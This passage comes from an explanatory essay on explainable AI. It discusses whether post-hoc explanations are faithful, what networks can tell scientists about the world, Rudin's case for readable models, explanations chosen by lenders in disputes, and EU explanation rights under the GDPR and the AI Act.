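| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Distance, direction and action matter to danger, so it is reasonable to prefer an AI that keeps track of them. The background was irrelevant, and an AI that relies on it may fail in a new location. Participants who understood this should have given higher ratings when the background varied. All participants had watched a video before the experiment that warned about pictures that are too similar, but on average the background made no significant difference to their ratings. The two ratings were less than five points apart for 40 participants, while 14 preferred matching backgrounds and only five preferred varied ones.

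They sometimes even rewarded reliance on the background. When the pictures showed the same action but different distances, ratings were higher if the backgrounds matched. This pattern suggests that a model has learned to use the location in place of a feature that matters.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question. They may have judged which features matter to danger, ignoring the rest, rather than what the AI relied on. The rating scale also leaves open the possibility that participants noticed the AI had used the background but still thought it had done its job, because its decision about the image was right. The study is therefore good evidence that people don't penalize reliance on an irrelevant feature, but weaker evidence that they fail to notice it. The participants were not railway or AI experts.

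According to Müller and Klausing, concept images have helped people detect irrelevant features in other studies, where the pictures isolated a single feature such as a watermark on a medical scan. A reader only has to recognize the watermark and know that it shouldn't matter. With whole scenes, the reader has to compare several pictures, notice what repeats and decide whether it should matter. Müller and Klausing cite Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study of planted shortcuts in support, but that study mainly found that explanations failed to reveal unknown shortcuts.

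### How researchers check explanations

Developers of explanation methods rarely test them on people. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. That share was between 19% and 20% in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language conference in 2025.

The researchers spot-checked a random selection of the language model's answers across 20 questions about the papers, so few or none of the checks can have concerned user studies. If the model's overall error rate of 12% also applied to this question, the figure could be about 11% even if almost no paper had a user study. But user studies are easier to recognize than most things the model had to look for, so the figure is probably roughly right.

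The same researchers surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Respondents could give several answers when asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Check | Share |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| A quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| A user study | 11.8% |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
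| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

The last two rows together make up the 23.5% of respondents who assumed faithfulness or did not evaluate it. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, mainly tests plausibility. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users.

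Their reasons for choosing a method were mostly practical. Just over half chose one because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. Similarly, several participants in the 2020 study of data scientists trusted SHAP or the GAM tool partly because it was publicly available and widely used.

The percentages are imprecise. Even in a random sample of 34 people, a result of 44.1% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. This sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. The sample also provides little evidence about industry, since 24 of the 34 respondents worked in universities and only six in companies.

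Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied. 44.1% said explanations had helped them significantly and another 32.4% said moderately, while only one person said they hadn't helped at all. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, each named by 58.8%, followed by debugging, at 52.9%.

The value of these reports depends on the goal. A developer who follows an explanation to a suspicious word or age, and then finds the fault in the data, has independent evidence that the explanation helped. Someone who uses explanations to increase trust may have no such evidence, because explanations can increase trust by making people accept more of a model's mistakes.

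## From an explanation of the model to a claim about the world

Data scientists who debug a model want to understand the model itself, but other scientists often train one to learn about something else, such as eyes, earthquakes or blood. Suppose a network recognises a disease in scans very accurately, and a well-tested heatmap shows that it relies on the edges of lesions. Oh and Jin argue that an accurate network and a faithful explanation, however good, are not enough to support a claim about the world, such as that the disease develops at the edges. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) express the hope behind such claims in *Explainable AI*, where they argue that explanation methods, combined with causal reasoning, allow "the extraction of causal mechanisms".

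### The chain from phenomenon to explanation

Oh and Jin describe the situation as a chain:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Here *f* is the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes, *h* is the trained network and *g* is the explanation. Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Scientists can check the left arrow by comparing the network's predictions with real outcomes (reliability) and the right one by comparing the explanation with the network (faithfulness). But they want to know the structure of *f*, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. The argument against getting there by the two checks runs as follows:

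1. Reliability depends only on outcomes, so two networks with the same outputs are equally reliable however they compute them.
2. Faithfulness depends only on the network, so a more detailed explanation adds detail about the network and nothing else.
3. A network can match every outcome of a phenomenon and still work differently from it.
4. A network that works like the phenomenon and one that doesn't can therefore pass both checks equally well, and passing them can't show which of the two a scientist has.

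The staircase light is an example of the third premise. Electricians commonly run two wires between the switches. Moving a switch connects it to the other wire, and the light comes on when both switches connect to the same one. One wire carries the current when only the first switch is up, and the other when only the second is. The original staircase network counts switches and corrects the count, which is nothing like the wiring. The alternative network has one unit for each of the two cases, so it resembles the wiring. Both networks predict the light perfectly, and someone could describe either faithfully. A person who had never seen inside the wall couldn't tell from the predictions and the description whether the network worked like the wiring.

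Someone who happened to train the alternative network would form a true belief about the wiring. Oh and Jin deny that this belief would be knowledge, because the same evidence would have supported a false belief if training had produced the counting network.

The argument is convincing for mechanisms but seems too strong for counterfactuals. Both networks correctly imply that moving either switch changes the light. If a network matches a phenomenon in every case, including cases someone creates on purpose, a faithful account of how its outputs depend on its inputs is also true of the phenomenon. Few networks could meet this condition. A network that reads retinal photographs can't, because a photograph is an effect of the patient's biology, and editing it doesn't change the patient.

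### Two replies to the argument

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, which Oh and Jin associate with the philosopher Juan Durán, scientists may believe a network's outputs because of its track record, without knowing how it works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A thousand correct diagnoses are a reason to believe the next one, but they do not establish a track record for claims about mechanisms, because nobody has checked any such claims.

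Another reply is to build known causes into the network's layout, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin object that the structure then comes from the person who chose the layout. The network may also carry out each permitted step in its own way, so the same problem returns at a finer level of detail. Their objection slightly understates what we can learn from such models. A scientist who assumes that a disease acts by one of two routes, and finds that the data favour one, has learned something that the assumption didn't contain. But the conclusion still depends on the assumption, which needs separate support.

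Oh and Jin say that careful scientists already act as if they accepted the argument. Before publishing a mechanism suggested by a network and a heatmap, these scientists would consult the literature and run further experiments. Oh had taken a more favourable view of explanations in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), comparing them to the reasons given by human experts, who often decide well but explain their decisions poorly. That paper argues that an approximate explanation can give justified insight if researchers state its limits and test it empirically. The two positions are still close, because both make justification depend on empirical testing.

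### X-ray networks that learned shortcuts

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of recent studies that had reported high accuracy. The 408 positive images came from publications and websites, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem.

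The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (symbols showing which side of the patient is which), the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To test whether the markers affected the model's output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images. The model gave an image higher odds of COVID-19 when it had the marker style of the positive source, and lower odds after the reverse swap. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect.

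The heatmaps were therefore right about the markers and helped expose the fault. But as Oh and Jin point out, the heatmaps showed reliance on a marker in the same way as reliance on the lungs. The researchers recognised the markers as a shortcut because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

Testing on images from new hospitals exposed this shortcut because marker styles differ between hospitals, but such tests can miss other shortcuts. The networks also relied on patients' positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their performance came from real signs of the disease. Half of the networks' performance had disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest may have depended on positioning.

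Oh and Jin turn this into a harder case. Suppose one network looks at the lungs and another at positioning:

| Patient | Lung network | Positioning network |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positioned like other sick patients | Positive | Positive |
| Healthy, positioned like other healthy patients | Negative | Negative |
| Sick, positioned like healthy patients | Positive | Negative |

If the third kind of patient never appears in the data, the networks give the same output for every patient, and more data of the same kind can't tell them apart. Someone has to alter an image so that it shows the disease without the usual positioning, or find a ward that positions all patients the same way. Both require knowledge of the disease or the ward that neither the network nor its explanation contains.

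Real data are rarely this tidy. A large hospital will have some sick patients in the "wrong" position, so ordinary testing will catch part of the problem. But a researcher who hasn't thought of positioning has no reason to look at those patients separately.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Even if the two checks can't establish a mechanism, they might still support a weaker claim. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between explaining how something could happen and explaining how it does. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, a board with two types of counters. A counter moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and this repeats until no counter moves. The board ends up segregated even though a counter can be in a local minority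 without moving.

This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that individual preferences alone could segregate a city. A how-actually explanation would have to show that they do so in real cities. Two decades later, William Clark's empirical tests provided limited evidence for that. The model hadn't changed, but researchers now had a reason to connect it to the world. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

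She argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main limit on what scientists can understand with a network, and compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking its inputs to the phenomenon | Link uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Extensive, since doctors already judge moles by appearance | Low |
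| 78 medical conditions, from patient records | Partial | Higher |
| Sexual orientation, from photographs of faces | Weak, and partly contrary | Highest |

The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 patients but had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because routine check-ups often include a diabetes test, so having had the test revealed little about a patient. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the development of disease.

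The third network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But many of the features it tracked, such as grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, were cultural and have no connection with prenatal hormones. The photographs showed only white Americans who were open about their orientation on dating websites, which limits the conclusions further.

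Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that equally opaque networks can differ in what we can learn from them, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter. To find out that a network tracks grooming and not the shape of a face, someone has to examine what it relies on. Existing knowledge links the appearance of a mole to melanoma, but it doesn't show that the network uses that appearance and not, say, a pen mark beside the mole. Sullivan partly accepts this, since she says heatmaps can rule out a network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

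Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable network with a faithful explanation can supply how-possibly explanations but not how-actually ones. They argue that even a how-possibly explanation needs outside support. It must fit prior theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or be open to an empirical test. The last condition is easy to meet, since researchers can test almost anything they can measure in a scan. *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026), a National University of Singapore notice about a paper Mengaldo co-wrote, stays within these limits. It suggests that learned patterns could point researchers towards new, testable explanations.

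### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) explains why a network can be useful to science even if nobody understands it. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they defend them. A network's opacity does no harm in discovery if the defence of the idea doesn't depend on the network. Opacity remains a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure.

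One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how strongly the network's loss responded to each geometric property and found that it responded most to three of them. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and gave a proof that holds whether or not the measurements were faithful to the network.

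Duede says that the scores only saved time, because the researchers could have tried combinations of the inputs instead. Trying combinations works for knots, where every input already has a mathematical meaning, but it wouldn't work for a retinal photograph, where researchers have no list of candidate features and need an explanation to help them think of some.

The other case is a network that forecast aftershock locations with an AUC of 0.85, while the best existing theory reached 0.583. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None of the three was an input to the network, and the researchers did not need to establish whether the network represented them internally. However, the match is initially evidence about the network, and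 the quantities become evidence about earthquakes when they forecast real aftershocks or fit the rest of geophysics. Duede locates the justification for the improved theory in this further evidence.

### Testing a retinal network's hints on new eyes

Researchers in medicine can't rely on a proof, so they need new data. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, designed such a study around the puzzle of sex and the retina. They trained a network on 4,746 images and used explanation tools to suggest differences between men's and women's eyes. They treated the tools as a source of ideas rather than a precise account of the network, and were generous in listing what the network seemed to use.

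Testing a long list of possible differences is likely to produce false positives. Even if none of the differences are real, one test in 20 will come out positive on average at the usual threshold, so 40 tests will give about two false positives. An earlier study compared about 40 retinal measurements on a single set of images without correcting for this. Delavari and colleagues used 100 new images to shorten their list and another 400 to test what was left, and they corrected for the number of tests.

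In the 400 images, the area around the optic disc was darker in men. Men's blood vessels also had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The differences were small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. Four of the five results concern the blood vessels, so those four are unlikely to be independent. Two of them only just passed the threshold.

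The largest difference is in the number of branching points. Assuming bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen man has more of them than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. Combining all five measurements would raise this only to about 65%, even if they were independent. The original retinal network reached 97%. It used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but most of the information that networks use to predict sex must still be unidentified.

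The study therefore gives reasonable support to a claim about eyes, and would even if the heatmaps had been unfaithful. It gives less support to a claim about the network, because a difference between men and women in 400 photographs doesn't show that the network used it. Delavari and colleagues say their method reveals the features that allow networks to make these predictions, but to show this they would have to change the feature in an image and see whether the output changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

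In the journal version, Delavari and colleagues taught the features to the 26 ophthalmologists who had been unable to tell men's eyes from women's. The ophthalmologists' performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations, so people can probably see and use at least some of the differences, whether or not the network uses them.

### The Alzheimer's biomarker

In January 2026, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and the biotechnology company Prima Mente announced that they had found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by interpreting a neural network. The primary account is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, and all the results below are the companies' own.

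Prima Mente's Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, processes fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. A classifier built on it learned to detect Alzheimer's from the samples of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and used gradients to find the entries that mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine entries accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that earlier work had linked to Alzheimer's.

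They then left Pleiades aside and built a simple, readable model from fragment lengths alone. It used 11 measurements, chosen from 2,478 candidates because they were consistently informative in repeated samples of the 81 people. The test was on 25 people from a separate cohort:

| Measurements in the simple model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
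| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is the right kind of test, because its result doesn't depend on the autoencoder having described Pleiades correctly. But 25 people is a very small sample. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the other two, so the advantage over methylation is uncertain.

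A larger sample would narrow the intervals but wouldn't explain why fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that it may track the disease itself or a confounder. For example, if clinics stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage broke up the DNA, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without being part of the disease. The companies' final model did no better than chance (0.51) on people with Parkinson's disease, and they suggest that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. A confounder present only in the Alzheimer's data would have produced the same result.

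Goodfire describes the finding more cautiously in its research report than on its *Life Sciences* page. The report calls it "an early proof-of-concept" and presents the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. That fits Duede's context of discovery, although researchers were already studying fragment lengths for cancer detection, and someone might have tried them for Alzheimer's anyway. The *Life Sciences* page, which advertises the company's services, calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large, general-purpose network). Goodfire also presents its work with Prima Mente as a customer story.

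No independent confirmation had been found by October 2026. The research report says validation in larger cohorts is underway. To rule out storage as the cause, researchers would also have to collect and process every blood sample the same way, and ideally measure the fragments without knowing who has the disease.

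## Whether to explain an opaque model or use a readable one

An explanation can misdescribe a model only because the two are separate objects. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes doing without the separate account. A readable model, such as a short list of rules, is its own explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

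1. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model for some inputs.
3. Readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, particularly on structured data (tables whose columns have plain meanings, such as age or income).
4. People should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole, loans or medical treatment.

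The policy she suggests is milder than the paper's title. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy an opaque model if a readable one performed equally well. As a weaker alternative, organisations that introduce an opaque model would have to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task. Neither rule would forbid an opaque model that is more accurate than the readable ones.

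### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

The first two premises fit surrogate models best. Rudin uses "explanation" for a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of an opaque model's behaviour. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has reason to doubt it in every case.

A surrogate can also agree with a model while depending on different features. Suppose a model predicts that defendants will reoffend whenever they have more than three prior arrests. Of 100 defendants, 50 live in the east of a city and 50 in the west, and 45 of the eastern group but only 5 of the western group have more than three prior arrests. A surrogate that predicts that everyone from the east will reoffend and no one from the west will agrees with the model on 90 defendants, 45 from each group, but the model doesn't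 use addresses.

Rudin thinks something similar may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling surrogates like this one "summaries of predictions".

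But a short account can be true. "Moving either switch changes the light" is true of the staircase network in every setting, although it leaves out how the network works. The integrated gradients scores of 1/3 and 2/3 for the fire alarm are also exact answers, but to a narrower question. The second premise should therefore be that a simpler explanation either gets something wrong or leaves something out.

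Rudin separately discusses explanations that omit information. In one of her examples, a heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as a heatmap of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Both heatmaps could correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but neither would explain why it classified the photograph as a husky.

### Explanations as idealisations

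In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) accepts that surrogates work differently from the models they explain and sometimes disagree with them. He argues that they can still give people real understanding, because scientific models misrepresent their subjects too. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. A well-known model of vampire bats sharing food with unsuccessful hunters treats the population as infinite and reproduction as asexual. These deliberate falsehoods, or idealisations, still help people understand gases and bats.

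Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its linear formula is simple enough to work out on paper. LIME marks unimportant features by setting their weights to zero, much as the gas law sets the effect of interactions to zero. By considering only inputs close to the original, it highlights the small changes a loan applicant could realistically make.

The comparison between a LIME explanation and the ideal gas law is weakest when it comes to knowing where an idealisation fails. Physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure and have other equations for those conditions. They can also add the interactions between molecules back term by term and see that the corrections are very small under ordinary conditions. Someone with a LIME explanation usually has no such knowledge of the network. Physicists also know that "no interactions" is a deliberate falsehood, whereas someone looking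 at a greyed-out background can't tell whether it was irrelevant to the network or LIME simplified it away.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, applies a stricter standard from the philosophy of science, under which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. She finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail it. Her example of a bad idealisation is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the simplification did not last.

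The same LIME weights can meet or fail this standard, depending on the question. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives each of the fire alarm's two sensors a weight of only 0.02. That is a fair simplification for someone asking whether losing one reading would silence the alarm, because it wouldn't. But for someone asking what set the alarm off, it leaves out the only two things that made a difference.

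Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to post-hoc explanation. He concedes that current methods may often be poorly supported, since they disagree with each other and can be manipulated. He also holds that a person denied a loan deserves true reasons, so if the lender says their income was too low, income must have driven the decision. His defence therefore supports post-hoc explanations least in the cases that worry Rudin most.

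### How accurate readable models are

Rudin's third premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it varies with the type of data. For tables, her best-known example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of the following is true:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20
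- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

This model had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. To find it, CORELS minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including.

A short list of inputs also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If people filling in a COMPAS survey get each of 130 answers wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in a survey is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

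However, COMPAS is a poor test of whether readable models can match deep networks. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret questionnaire with 130 factors was no more accurate than three rules. That is a good reason not to buy the questionnaire, but it is little evidence about networks with millions of parameters.

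In a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build an opaque model that predicted which borrowers would default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on the data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. But being able to read the results led the team to correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

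Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. With limited data, many different models usually come close to the best possible accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a larger set is more likely to contain a readable one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but even a large set could consist entirely of opaque models, and searching it can take a lot of computation and expertise.

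Rudin's evidence is also several years old. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that their pre-trained network clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Anyone who relies on her premise should therefore compare both kinds of model on their own data, as her weaker proposal would require.

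A readable model is harder to define for images, because a rule about single pixels would be meaningless to people. Rudin's example is a network with an added prototype layer, which learns to pick out typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The similarities are a faithful explanation because the network calculates its answer from them. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from.

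But they are only partly readable. A person can see that the network matched one head with another, but opaque layers compute the similarity, so the match might depend on colour, shape or something else. Fleisher also notes that many developers still see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation.

For language models, Rudin's alternative does not currently exist. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote in 2026 that such models "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations" and that post-hoc methods are often the only way to understand them. They still prefer readable models where feasible, so their position limits Rudin's third premise without retracting it. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) goes further and argues that language models have removed Rudin's choice in many domains, since nobody can replace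 a language model with a decision tree.

A decision that uses a language model may not need it at every step, even though nobody can replace the whole model with a readable one. Leonelli's example is eligibility for a state benefit, which depends on a few facts such as employment, income, residency and past contributions. In the proposed design, a language model extracts these facts from documents. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, then draws the conclusion. Experts specify the network in advance, and an applicant could challenge a particular fact or connection.

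The proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly from the wrong income. But an applicant can compare an income figure with the payslip, which is much easier than checking a heatmap or a self-explanation. Rudin's argument therefore still applies to many decisions that involve language models, because the language model can extract the data from documents while a model that people can inspect makes the decision.

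People may still use a readable model poorly. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its errors.

### Relying on tested performance

Some philosophers think that explanation matters less than either side of this debate assumes. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people want explanations to serve other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue these goals directly. For example, a bank can check for discrimination by comparing its model's error rates for different groups, without knowing how the model works.

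Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply reliabilism to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that evidence from technical tests, expert knowledge and an opaque system's record of successes and failures can justify doctors in relying on it. Medicine has precedents for this, such as aspirin, which doctors could see was effective and prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

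This is a strong argument for using a well-tested system under the conditions of the test, but the results may no longer apply when conditions change. Suppose a network detects a disease by looking for a marker that appears on 98% of sick patients' X-rays and 2% of healthy patients'. It will be right 98% of the time at that hospital, however many patients the test covers. At a hospital that uses the marker on half of all X-rays regardless of illness, it will be right half the time. The COVID-19 networks had a milder form of this problem. The aspirin comparison is misleading here because patients' bodies differ much less between hospitals than X-ray markers do.

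Rudin's example of a sudden failure is BreezoMeter's air-quality model, whose results Google displayed during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. The fires may have been unlike anything the model had handled before, but outsiders couldn't check because the model was proprietary.

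In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medical models as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that they work in new settings. If a model is readable, people can spot such problems before they move it. Rudin describes an X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine. A doctor who saw that word in a rule list could object to it before the hospital bought new machines. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault, but the experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that this is too optimistic when nobody suspects a particular fault.

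Defenders of reliability can reply that people should test a system again in each new setting and monitor it afterwards. These checks are sensible for readable models too, but they require correct answers to compare with the outputs. A hospital may get those answers from later diagnoses, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. It therefore can't directly measure how often its rejections were wrong.

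Reliability also doesn't help much with individual complaints. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rejected applicant still can't tell whether their own rejection was a mistake.

### Explanations in a dispute

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial situations. In a cooperative situation, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial one, such as a dispute over a loan, the lender provides the explanation and has a reason to prefer one that the applicant can't use against it.

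Several explanations usually fit the same output, so the lender can choose. Suppose its model adds one point for each thousand dollars of income and subtracts ten points if the applicant lives in the north of the city. An applicant from the north earns $40,000. Northern applicants earn $41,000 on average. Applicants as a whole earn $43,000 on average, and half of them live in the north. The applicant's SHAP values depend on which group is the reference:

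| Reference group | Income | District |
|---|---|---|
| Northern applicants | −1 | 0 |
| All applicants | −3 | −5 |

Both rows are correct. A lender that doesn't want to mention the district can use northern applicants as the reference group and give income as the only reason.

The lender can also choose the explanation method, its settings and even the model. On a common German credit data set, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP values for the same person. A regulator could prescribe a method and a reference group, but the lender could still influence the explanations somewhat by choosing the model.

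Bordt and colleagues argue that the ordinary choices already allow providers to produce explanations that nobody can contest, though some providers may also manipulate explanations deliberately.

They conclude that an outside examiner should test the model directly. Even checking whether an explanation is consistent with the model requires permission to run the model on chosen inputs. An examiner with that permission can change the district and see whether the decision changes, or compare decisions for different groups, without needing the lender's explanation.

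This is a convincing reason not to rely on the lender's account. But they go too far in saying that complicated models have no true reasons for their decisions. There may be no unique list of the most important reasons, but if the model in the example did not use the district at all, an explanation that blamed the district would be false. Explanations that examiners produce themselves can still help them decide what to test.

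A readable model would probably reduce the problem, since everyone could see that it deducts ten points for living in the north. Bordt and colleagues expect this but knew of no research on readable models in disputes. Even then, the lender could choose whichever readable model in the Rashomon set suited it best. Rudin considers this freedom an advantage because experts can pick a model that makes sense to them.

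### What the law requires

Bordt and colleagues found in 2022 that EU law contained no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the words "to obtain an explanation" appear only in its preamble, which is not binding in the same way. Bordt and colleagues expected the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what these provisions meant.

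The Court largely did so on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she might not be able to pay. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

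A merely plausible explanation is hard to reconcile with the phrase "actually applied." Leonelli repeats a 2017 argument that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require faithfulness, but that argument is hard to defend for the GDPR after this ruling. However, the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness. It suggested giving a counterfactual, but a company with a hundred true counterfactuals can choose which one to give.

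The person who receives the explanation normally can't check it, because the ruling doesn't entitle them to run the model. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Either could ask an expert to test the model, but the ruling doesn't always require this. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

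Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It can apply even when a person takes part in the decision. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

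The article doesn't explicitly require these explanations to be faithful to the model. An explanation that gave false reasons would hardly be meaningful, but an organisation might satisfy the article by saying a credit score was one of three factors, without explaining the score. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, which may have bought it from another company and be unable to examine it. Supervisory authorities can demand documentation and, under some conditions, access to the system, but the affected person has no right to test it.

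Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for the high-risk systems the article covers to 2 December 2027. People may be unable to make much use of Article 86 before then, because it depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk. One could still argue that the article already applies, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

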